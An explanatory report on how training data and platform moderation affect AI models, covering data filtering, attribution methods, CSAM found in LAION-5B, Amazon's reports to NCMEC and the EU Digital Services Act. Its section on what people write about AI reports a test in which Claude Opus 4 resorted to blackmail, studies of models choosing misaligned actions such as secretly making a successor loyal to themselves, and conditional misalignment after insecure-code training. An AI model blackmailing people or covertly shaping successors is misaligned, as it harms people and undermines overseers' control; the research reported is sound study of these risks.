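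The filtered models could still use information they were given. They answered well when a question came with the abstract of a paper containing the answer. A chatbot that can search the web could therefore recover much of what its training data lacked, if the information was still online.

### Why a tone is harder to remove than a fact

O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering had worked for biology when Maini's and Li's groups had found that removing harmful text could backfire. They also tested Maini's models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to turn harmful through further training.

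Their explanation separates knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A technical fact about a virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out. Being rude or obeying a harmful request takes no specialist knowledge, and a model can pick up the words from novels, news reports and ordinary arguments. It may also need examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should avoid.

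This is a hypothesis, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiments also differ in other ways. The biology tests measured whether a model could pick the right answer, while Maini's group measured whether it would comply with a request. But the distinction fits the results better than a general rule that filtering helps or that it harms.

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind showed that a developer can make posts less toxic and still train a model on the facts in them. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board without the abuse. The average toxicity score fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the score for conversations Gemini had invented itself. They also used Gemini to turn facts in the original messages into 5,000 quiz questions. A small model trained on the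 rewritten messages answered 92% of the questions correctly, more than it did before that training. Rewriting takes a lot of computation, in the worst case perhaps a third of what is needed to train a model on the same text.

Deleting insults from a health forum may have little lasting effect on how polite a model is, because its training data will include insults from other sites and the developer will train it to be polite anyway. Deleting every account of an unusual side effect is more likely to have a lasting effect, as with the biology filter, at least if few other sites describe the side effect. In that case, a web search won't help the chatbot either.

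### What people write about AI

Forums also shape what models learn about AI itself. The post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* raised the concern that models trained on predictions of treacherous AI will behave treacherously. In May 2026, Anthropic said this was probably why its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail in a test the year before. According to The Next Web (2026), the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic did not base this belief on a comparison with a Claude model trained without such text.

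Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Alignment Pretraining*, with much smaller models. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, they removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which included most text about AI and text about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. The other two used ordinary web text plus AI-written documents that made up about 1% of the data. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

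The team then asked each model questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers or users would want. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could secretly make the successor loyal to it. The added documents covered situations like those in one set of questions. The team kept a second set that the documents didn't cover, to see whether any effect carried over.

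| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions the documents covered | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary discussion of AI did make these models choose worse. But adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and extra bad examples had no effect on the held-back questions. After all four versions received the same assistant training, the one that had seen extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text, which resembles the 4chan result. But when the researchers added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived the later training.

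These two-choice questions are very different from real decisions by an AI system, and the team could pretrain each version only once. The results make Anthropic's explanation more plausible but don't confirm it, because Claude is far larger than these models and went through much more extensive training after pretraining.

Moderators have little reason to delete gloomy posts about AI. Filtering helps only if it catches about 90% of the problem text, according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, and no single forum hosts close to that share. Deleting warnings about AI would also deprive human readers of a debate they may need. Developers can add stories about well-behaved AI to training data without deleting anyone's posts.

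### How much later training can undo

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining text will matter less over time. The group, which publishes AI forecasts, expected reasoning training to grow from 1–10% of training computation to about half by 2026. It guessed that this later training would come to shape a model's values more, but said it knew of no formal argument linking computation to influence. Tice and colleagues found that a large gap between models pretrained on different text survived later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one that had seen good examples. But their study didn't include the heavy reasoning training that AI Futures Project had in mind, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

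Later training can also hide an effect without removing it. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which its misaligned answers almost disappeared in standard tests. But when they added a system prompt about coding, similar to the first round of training, the model still gave some misaligned answers, notably to two of the eight test questions. A developer that ran only the standard tests would have thought the problem was solved. The bad data came after pretraining, so the result may not fully apply to abuse in a pretraining corpus.

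Xing and colleagues had less success repairing Llama. They increased its training in following instructions tenfold, to almost five times as many tokens as the junk posts, but its accuracy on the science questions remained 17.3 points below the original model's.

How a developer presents a post during training can also matter. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers trained a model with about 7 billion parameters on 24,000 persuasive, toxic replies from Change My View, a subreddit where people invite others to argue with their opinions. During training, they told the model to write a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five instructions they tried made the finished model less abusive than a comparison method did. The choice of instruction changed what the model learned from the same replies, and the subreddit's moderators had no influence over that choice.

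### What moderators can infer

Moderators can't infer a post's effect on a model from its effect on readers. A popular joke does readers no harm, but a model trained on enough short, popular posts may reason less well. A forum should remove an abusive reply because it can drive someone away, even though a developer might have used the reply to teach a model what abuse looks like. A forum may also be right to delete a patient's post about a rare side effect if it includes dangerous advice about doses, but a model may then lack information about the side effect.

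The effect on a model also depends on things moderators don't know: what share of the corpus their forum will supply, whether the developer will rewrite or drop abusive text, when in training the developer will use it, and how the developer will correct the model afterwards. Li's model with 4chan text in its corpus was more toxic than the clean one before steering, but much less toxic after it. A forum that tightened its rules to improve AI could therefore make its members worse off without improving any model.

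## Tracing a model's behaviour to a platform's decision

Suppose a chatbot tells someone that an antidepressant has no sexual side effects, and a journalist discovers that a large health forum had deleted every post in which patients described them. Many people would blame the forum. To justify that, they would have to show that the deletions changed the training data, that this changed the model, and that the change in the model caused the wrong answer.

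Researchers who train models on 4chan posts or scripted news know exactly what text they added, so they can compare the model with one trained without it. Someone complaining about a commercial chatbot has only its answer from which to infer the cause.

### Three links to prove

The deletions changed the corpus only if the posts would otherwise have entered it. Suppose the forum deleted 1,000 posts and a crawler would have copied half of them. Suppose also that the developer's filter would have kept 13% of those, the same share of Common Crawl that the RefinedWeb recipe kept. The deletions would then have kept 65 posts out of the corpus. If the crawler visited before the moderators acted, the deletions might not have kept any out.

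Losing 65 posts might not change the model if other sources describe the same side effect. Even if the model learned less about it, something else could explain the answer. The company running the chatbot may have instructed it in the system prompt to avoid sexual subjects, later training may have rewarded reassuring answers, or a web search may have turned up a bad page. An investigator could test some of these explanations by asking the model the same question without the system prompt or the search, if the company allowed it.

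### The effect as a formula

The effect of a platform's decision is the difference between how models behave with the actual corpus and how they would behave with the counterfactual corpus, the one that would have existed had the platform decided differently:

effect = E[*m*(*θ*(*D*))] − E[*m*(*θ*(*D*′))]

- *D* is the actual corpus and *D*′ is the counterfactual corpus.
- *θ*(*D*) is the finished model that results from training on *D*, and *θ*(*D*′) is the one that results from *D*′ when everything else, including later training, stays the same.
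- *m* is a measurement of behaviour, such as the percentage of answers about the drug that wrongly deny the side effect.
- E is the average over many training runs.

If models trained on *D* deny the side effect in 30% of answers on average, and models trained on *D*′ do so in 10%, the deletions raised the rate by 20 percentage points.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of difference "mean influence". The average is necessary because developers start with random parameters and shuffle the text, so training twice on the same corpus gives two different models. But an average can hide a change in how much the models differ. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed one data point in a small example, the average prediction moved only modestly, while predictions varied far more from model to model. A platform's deletions could similarly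 make answers less consistent without making them much worse on average.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measured how much chance affects the results of retraining by training small models on random subsets of their data, several times per subset. The ratio of the variance due to chance to the variance due to the choice of data was typically 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for the language model GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, also a language model. If this ratio is *λ* and researchers average *R* training runs per subset, even a perfect method of predicting the effects of data can reach a correlation of only 1/√(1 + *λ*/*R*) with the results. With one run per subset, the limit is 0.48 for the image classifier and 0.85 for GPT-2. With five, the image classifier's limit rises to 0.77. One retrained model is therefore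 weak evidence about a platform's decision, particularly if the decision affected only a little text.

A user's complaint also concerns one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, and cannot predict how an existing model would have behaved with different data. It proposes holding the random choices in training fixed so that only the data varies. This requires a record of those choices, which only the developer could have kept.

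*D*′ is itself partly guesswork, because an investigator can put the deleted posts back into a corpus but can't know what else people would have written if the forum had left them up. Other patients might have replied, and some might have joined the forum because of the posts.

### Retraining with and without the text

The most direct way to estimate the effect is to train models on both corpora. The groups that removed text about dangerous biology and about AI did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. Doing it with a large commercial model for every complaint would cost far too much, but smaller models may be good enough. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changing the training data generally had very similar effects on the predictions of large models and of models up to 175 times smaller, but that models 370 times smaller tended to be poor guides. A developer could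 therefore investigate a serious complaint for a small fraction of what the large model cost to train, although similar predictions don't guarantee similar chatbot answers after further training.

Retraining can also show that the obvious text wasn't essential. For *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as which country a city is the capital of. They removed every sentence that named both parts of a fact, such as the city and the country, and many that named only one. The share of facts the model got right in all three phrasings of a question fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%.

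This small net change was the result of larger losses and gains. The second model lost 261 facts that the first had learned, but it correctly answered some questions that the first had got wrong. For example, a model that had wrongly given Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic could answer Prague once the sentences about Warsaw were removed. A forum that deletes posts about one drug could conceivably change a model's answers about another.

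### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of a training text without retraining. The standard formula is:

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is a training text, *q* is the answer under investigation, and *L* is the model's error in predicting a text. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists, for each parameter, how much the error on *z* would change if that parameter rose slightly. The Hessian *H* describes how the average error on the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, gives more weight to parameter changes that would do little damage to the model's other predictions. The ᵀ means that we multiply the two lists number by number and add the results.

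Training on the text *z* moves the model's parameters in a certain direction, and the formula estimates how much moving in that direction helps the model produce the answer *q*. A positive score means that the model would have been less likely to produce *q* without *z*.

The full Hessian of a model with a billion parameters would have 10^18 entries, so researchers use approximations. With these, influence functions have worked on a 52-billion-parameter model, and *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored all 365 million passages of a 160-billion-token corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model. *TiKMiX* (2025) describes scoring individual texts as needing too much computation for large-scale pretraining and scores whole domains instead, which suits questions about whole forums quite well.

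The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the error can't fall further, and developers rarely train for that long. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore checked whether the scores pick out the right text. Their models had been trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and retraining had already shown which text each model needed to answer a question. For each question, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring texts were of the right kind.

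The results varied by task. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the relevant grammatical pattern. For reflexive words such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while an ordinary keyword search found the right sentences every time. The best figure for facts was 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. In one leading method's Wikipedia results, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also scored highly.

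An investigator who used this method on the antidepressant answer might therefore get a list of pages that mention the drug but not its side effects. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame" or unfair payments to data owners. The scores may behave differently in much larger models, where earlier research suggests they reflect more abstract similarities.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed a language model's training data. According to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), no method was best at every task in a benchmark that covered toxicity filtering and tracing facts. In a dispute, experts hired by a platform and a developer could therefore choose different methods and blame different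 websites. Influence estimates are more useful for choosing which text to test by retraining than as evidence on their own.

### Matching exact words

A much faster approach is to search the corpus for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool's index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so a computer can find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary.

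The tool first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the corpus. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest words, about 23 stretches for an answer of average length, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely they match the whole conversation. This takes about four and a half seconds. For most pretraining documents, the tool also shows the address of the original web page, which identifies the platform.

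The matches can show that a phrase was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as causes of the answer. A model could have learned a common phrase from any of thousands of pages, or put it together itself. A model can also learn from a post and paraphrase it, in which case there may be no match to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but was ineffective above 15, because each new name broke the match. Matches would break in the same way if a chatbot paraphrased a patient's account.

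OLMoTrace also needs the complete training data, so only OpenAI could build such a tool for its own models.

### Testing whether a text was in the training data

When a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can try a membership inference test, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether it trained on a given text. One sign that it did is an unusually low error on that text. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) applied one of the strongest tests to models with up to a billion parameters. The test worked, but in practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, it identified the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also required training many comparison models, which an outsider can't do for a commercial model.

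*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains why membership inference tests, which try to detect whether a model was trained on a particular text, make poor evidence. To convince a judge, a forum would have to show how often the test gives a false positive. That requires knowing how the model would have treated the text if it had never trained on it, which nobody outside the developer can find out.

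The paper accepts three kinds of proof: watermarks hidden in the text, extraction of the text from the model, and random "canaries". A forum could make a canary by generating 1,000 random strings and publishing one of them. If the model later predicts that string better than the other 999, the chance of this happening by luck is one in 1,000. A canary in a post that moderators later removed could show that the post entered the corpus before its removal. But it wouldn't show that any post on the site affected any of the model's answers.

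### Why deleted posts are the hardest case

All these tools work best on text that is in the corpus. A search can't return a post that isn't there, whether it ranks results by influence or by matching words. A membership test might suggest that the model never trained on the post, but it wouldn't show whether moderators removed it, the crawler missed it, or the developer filtered it out.

If the platform kept the deleted posts, an investigator could use the influence formula to estimate roughly what adding them to the corpus would do, although Sindlinger's tests checked only text that the models had trained on. A better approach would be to run the posts through the developer's own filter, add those that pass to the corpus, and train several small models with them and several without. Comparing the two groups' answers about the drug would give a direct estimate of the posts' effect.

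Neither the platform nor the developer has much reason to help the other establish who was at fault, so an independent auditor would probably need access to the deleted posts, the filter and the corpus.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

Tracing may be easier where everyone agrees that a platform should have removed something. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest example, because it is illegal and platforms can detect known images using lists of digital fingerprints called hashes.

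LAION-5B is a list of about 5.8 billion links to images, with captions, which the non-profit LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that hundreds of the links led to known child sexual abuse images. Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, sent suspicious links to a Microsoft service that compares images with known hashes, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The researchers did not download the images themselves. They confirmed that 1,008 links led to abuse material or likely abuse material.

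Some of the images were on large platforms, including Reddit and X. Interviewed by Hendrix (2023) for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel suggested that this was because platforms usually scan images at upload. They can therefore miss images posted before scanning began and images whose hashes were added to the lists later. Thiel recommended that platforms rescan old posts.

Thiel said LAION could also have filtered out all the known images while assembling the dataset if it had consulted a child safety organisation. Instead, it relied on keywords and its own classifier. 404 Media found public chats showing that LAION's leaders had known such material might get into their datasets.

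LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a repaired version in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports that it matched the dataset against more than 16 million hashes from child protection organisations and removed 2,236 links, more than half of which were probably already dead. It could do this without opening any link because in early 2023 it had stored a hash of every image to stop people from swapping in false images.

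A public list of the removed links would have been a directory of illegal images. LAION hid the illegal links by removing tens of millions of others at the same time, most of them because the images looked sexually explicit. Anyone with an old copy can delete the links that are missing from the new version without learning which ones were illegal.

Removing the images from the dataset didn't change the models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, an older version of Stable Diffusion that the Stanford team had criticised stayed easily available until the day before the cleaned dataset came out. Thiel estimated that probably thousands of other models were derived from that version.

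Nobody can yet trace an illegal image that one of these models generates to a platform's failure to remove a particular photograph. LAION-5B contains only links, so each developer downloaded the images at a different time, and some had disappeared by then. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, so nobody could examine what they had once led to. The effect of the abuse images on the models is also uncertain. The Stanford report, as quoted by The Blaze, says they probably had some influence, but that a model may be able to produce such images without them by combining what it learned from other pictures.

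We can hold someone responsible without settling whether a platform's decision caused a model's behaviour. As in Thompson's oil well example, we can name the safety checks that platforms, LAION and the developers skipped.

### Amazon's million reports

In the United States, companies report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the reports to the police. NCMEC received 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025, most of them from Amazon. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation, explains that Amazon had been scanning data gathered to train AI models. Amazon removed the suspect files before training.

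The reports were of no use to the police. NCMEC's Fallon McNulty told Bloomberg that Amazon had given almost no information about where the material came from or whether it was still online, and that the reports were "inactionable". NCMEC also told a Stanford researcher that the reports didn't even include the files or their hashes, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. Because the reporting form had a single box for anything to do with generative AI, journalists and politicians had believed for six months that Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, when none of them did.

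Amazon said that it couldn't supply the missing details because of how it had obtained the data. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024. But according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, NCMEC later told the Senate that an Amazon representative had described the systems as "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content. If so, the details were missing at least partly because Amazon chose not to record them. Other companies filed more than 12,000 reports of such material in training data in 2025, by NCMEC's count, and McNulty said that other companies' reports had included key details.

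In a letter to the committee's chairman on 22 April 2026, Amazon (2026) wrote that its staff had reviewed all 1,098,047 reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms. The other 4,376, about one in 250, were confirmed abuse material. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, so the number of reports was a poor measure of how much illegal material the platforms had missed. NCMEC said it had learned of the false alarms only in January.

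In the same letter, Amazon said it had now identified web addresses for the confirmed material, where available, and had given them to NCMEC. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, by August Amazon's reports included source addresses and file names, and its staff were checking material from the public web before reporting it. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that better reports from Amazon and two other companies have made it easier to ask websites to remove material.

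The case shows that developers who record their sources can tell a platform what its moderators missed. Amazon removed the files before training, so the case provides no evidence about whether a platform's failure altered a model.

### Records that would close the gaps

Each uncertainty in the antidepressant example corresponds to a record that somebody could keep.

| What is uncertain | Record that would help | Who could keep it |
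|---|---|---|
| Whether a post was online when the crawler came | Times of removals and restorations; date and time of each crawled copy | Platform; crawl operator |
| Whether a post entered the corpus | Source address and hash of every document | Dataset maker; developer |
| Whether a filter would have dropped a deleted post anyway | The exact version of the filter | Dataset maker; developer |
| Whether the missing text altered the model | The deleted text; random settings and order of the training data | Platform; developer |
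| Whether something else caused the answer | Model version, system prompt and search results for the conversation | Company running the chatbot |

Source lists and hashes are the easiest records to justify keeping. They take up little space compared with the documents, and LAION's hashes proved useful for a purpose nobody had in mind when the organisation stored them. They would help show whether a post was in the corpus, though a hash only matches an identical copy. Proving an effect on the model would still require retraining, and liability law would determine how certain the result must be.

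Removal logs are more difficult because retraining would require them to include the deleted content, and a platform shouldn't keep illegal images for this purpose, or posts that their authors chose to delete. A woman who deletes her own post about her antidepressant should be able to trust that it is gone. If a moderator removes it instead, the platform could keep a copy for a limited time, tell her so, and let only an independent auditor see it. For posts that she deletes herself, the platform could at least keep a count by subject, so that the auditor knows how much is missing.

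## Risk duties under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, already requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. They must also look for ways their services could harm society, and reduce the risks they find. A regulator can fine a company for failing to examine a risk, without proving which decision harmed which person. If these duties cover effects on AI models, regulators could avoid much of the difficulty of tracing a chatbot's answer to a forum's deletions.

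### Which services have to assess risks

The DSA sorts online services into tiers and adds duties at each one. The lowest tier covers any "intermediary service", such as an internet provider, that carries or stores other people's information. Hosting services, which store what users give them, must also tell users why their posts were restricted. Online platforms are hosting services that make users' content public, and all but the smallest companies running them must let users appeal these restrictions.

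The top tier consists of very large online platforms and very large online search engines. The European Commission can designate a service as very large if 10% of the EU's population, currently 45 million people, visits it each month (Peers, 2026). The Commission is the main supervisor of these services, according to one of its question-and-answer pages, while national regulators supervise the rest.

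Only services that the Commission has listed as very large have to assess risks to society. A small health forum that removes the woman's post about her antidepressant must tell her why, but it doesn't have to consider how its removals affect public knowledge of the drug. Common Crawl isn't on the list either.

### From risk report to audit

Article 34 requires a very large service to assess "any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from its design or functioning, from its related systems, or from the way people use it. The act lists four kinds of risk:

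- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to civic discourse, elections or public security
- harm to public health, to children or to people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

A company has to assess these risks at least once a year, and again before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. It must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but it can choose its own scale. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that Snapchat rated severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and X on five, while Google used no scale at all. Most companies rate each risk twice, before and after counting their safeguards. Facebook, for example, put child sexual abuse material in tier 5 before safeguards and tier 2 after them. The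 reliability of the second rating depends on how accurately the company judges its own safeguards.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The company must consider how these measures affect users' rights, especially freedom of expression, so it can't just delete more posts. Facebook's 2025 assessment lists the removal of posts that broke no rules as a risk to free expression. A very large health forum would already have to consider whether it wrongly deletes patients' reports of side effects, though to protect its members rather than to improve any AI model.

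Under Article 37, independent auditors check each year whether the company has met its duties. Within a month of receiving the audit, the company must report what it has done about the auditors' recommendations. It must also publish its risk assessments and audits and send them to the Commission and the national regulator. Separate rules give approved researchers access to some of its data.

### How the Commission enforces the duties

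The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram suggests that companies must do more than name a risk in a report. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual assessments. The Commission also objects that Meta didn't study specific tactics, such as AI-generated videos of public figures recommending an investment.

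These findings date from 3 December 2026 and are not a final decision. Meta can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission can issue a decision and a fine only after these steps.

Enforcing these duties takes a long time. The online marketplace Temu joined the act's top tier in May 2024, and the Commission fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. PPC Land (2026) gives these dates and notes that the act sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case. Fines against X and the marketplace AliExpress bring the total to about €870 million, according to Hajdari, in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. A developer might train several generations of models on a platform's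 posts before a case about those posts ended.

### Could harm through an AI model count?

The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the act doesn't mention AI training. Whether a platform has to consider its effects on AI models therefore depends on the general wording of Article 34, and the question appears to be untested.

The act's risk duties are worded broadly. Under Recital 84, part of the act's explanatory introduction, companies should consider all algorithmic systems that may be relevant, "paying attention to the related data collection and use practices". *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) concludes from this that the act's scope is rather wide. Selling users' posts to a developer is a use of data in the ordinary sense, and copying a forum with a crawler is arguably a use of the service. The risks listed in the act include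 harm to public health, which a chatbot could cause by denying a drug's side effects, and harm to civic discourse, which it could cause by repeating propaganda. A harm counts if it is foreseeable, even if it hasn't happened yet.

One objection to this reading is that the developer decides what to train on and how to sell the model, and the false answer appears in the developer's product, not on the forum. Yaşar describes the DSA as primarily a law about intermediaries and their responsibility for other people's content on their services. The examples in Recital 84 are recommender and advertising systems, which platforms run themselves. The reading would also need some limit, or a platform would have to predict everything anyone might do with a public web page.

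But the Commission and the Board already count some harms that happen outside the platform. Scam advertisements on Facebook typically lead to fraudulent pages outside it, where the scammers ask for payment details. The Board's overview of systemic risks includes hate speech that leads to physical violence, whose victims may never have used the platform. In both cases, the harm also depends on another person's decision, so the fact that a developer's decisions intervene shouldn't be enough to exclude AI training.

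It is harder to show that the risk is large enough to matter. No experiment has yet measured how an ordinary platform's moderation affects a commercial model. A platform could honestly rate the risk as low for any subject that people discuss on many other sites. It would have more trouble defending that rating for a rare illness whose patients mostly write on one of its forums.

The argument for a duty is stronger when the platform sells its text, because it then knows the buyer and can set conditions. I think a very large platform that licenses posts for training should have to assess the effects, but the act's wording doesn't settle whether it must.

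Reddit could respond to such an assessment without changing its moderation. Deleting lawful posts to improve a model would restrict users' speech for a benefit nobody has demonstrated. Reddit could instead tell licensees why a post was removed and notify them if a moderator restores it. It could also check whether any forum's removals had eliminated most of what its members wrote on a subject. These measures would cost little compared with what the licences earn.

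### What the published risk reports contain

The Board must publish a report each year on the most prominent and recurrent risks. The first report, from November 2025, named its risk chapters after the four categories in Article 34, none of which refers to AI training. Watolla criticises the report for mostly summarising what companies and campaigners had already written, without examining which risks were most common or which safeguards worked.

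Watolla also objects that the first report left out foreseeable risks, citing the Board's statement that it does not give an overview of risks that "would have materialised". The Board more likely meant that it was listing possible harms without claiming that they had occurred. If so, its approach would allow a future report to cover a risk as uncertain as the effect of moderation on models.

The second report, by the European Board for Digital Services (2026), does connect moderation with training. It mentions hash checks on uploads, and similar safeguards that some companies report using to keep illegal or "policy-violating" content out of AI training data. The passage names no companies and doesn't specify whether the safeguards apply to data that platforms sell to others. Still, it shows that some very large services consider what their moderation rules mean for training, at least when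 deciding what to leave out.

In the report's discussion of public health, independent researchers are also cited as telling the Board that AI features built into platforms could increase health misinformation, partly because of their training data. People use these features on the platform itself, which makes the features easier to fit into Article 34 than a model that another company trains on the platform's posts.

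Wikipedia's 2025 assessment, in a passage that the Board quotes, warns that people interested in a political outcome could organise campaigns to insert misleading material and deceive readers. A false edit that stays up until a crawler visits could also end up in a training corpus. Extending the assessment from readers to models would be a small step, and Wikipedia could use evidence it already collects, such as how long false edits usually last.

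The Board gives companies little help with such questions. It lists safeguards without recommending any of them as good practice, and it warns that nothing in its report is guidance on complying with the act.

### Reddit and ChatGPT join the top tier

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated Reddit and the games platform Roblox as very large online platforms, and ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's list of supervised services, Reddit had reported 57.2 million monthly users in the EU and ChatGPT 159.1 million. The designations brought the total number of supervised services to 28.

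ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox have four months to meet the extra duties, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the deadline as the end of November, but that would allow only three months.

Reddit's first risk assessment will be a good test of whether platforms consider AI training, because Reddit earns money from it. The law firm Slaughter and May expects misinformation and moderation to be particularly difficult for the company because users run its communities. Volunteers' decisions should still fall within Article 34, which covers both how a service functions and how people use it. Reddit couldn't omit a mistaken ban on medical accounts from its assessment just because a volunteer moderator imposed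 it.

### Why a chatbot can be a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, even though it answers in prose rather than with a list of links. Some websites block OpenAI's crawlers, but Google doesn't index every page either. Recital 119 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, supports this reading by explaining that a chatbot can act as a search engine if it searches the web and combines the results with its model's existing knowledge.

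Lorente and Gardhouse would also cover answers that ChatGPT gives from its model alone, because the user still asks a question and gets information that came from the web. They compare training with indexing, in which a search engine catalogues pages so it can find them again. As evidence, they cite research suggesting that models retrieve some facts through fairly simple internal calculations.

The comparison fails for accountability because a search engine's operator can trace each result to its source page and quickly remove that page from the results, which is rarely possible with a trained model. The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to information that the service has "indexed", which Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge could be a problem for answers given without a search.

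In its brief explanation, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and therefore qualifies as a search engine. According to Hajdari, the figure of about 159 million users that OpenAI disclosed was also for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission hadn't published the full decision by early November, so whether it accepts the wider argument about training is unclear.

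Lorente and Gardhouse also wanted the Commission to treat ChatGPT partly as a platform, because users can publish customised versions of it for others to use. Other scholars they cite object that a chatbot doesn't host users' content in the usual sense, because the model writes the answers. The Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, despite calling it a hybrid.

### Do OpenAI's duties reach its training data?

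The duties apply to the service, but it would be hard to assess ChatGPT while ignoring how OpenAI made the model. Article 34 covers algorithmic systems, and the model is the most important one in ChatGPT. According to the Commission's announcement, the Commission can also investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system". If OpenAI found that ChatGPT often gives false information about antidepressants, it would have to investigate why as part of any serious assessment. One possible reason is that the training data lacks patients' accounts. The Commission's complaint that Meta overlooked specific scam tactics suggests that a general warning about inaccurate answers wouldn't be enough.

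However, Article 35 lets OpenAI choose the remedy. It could leave the training data as it is and have ChatGPT search a medical database whenever someone asks about a drug. If this worked, OpenAI would reduce the risk without learning what information its data lacked or which platform had removed that information. The duty therefore covers training data as a possible cause of harm, but doesn't require OpenAI to correct the data if it can reduce the risk another way.

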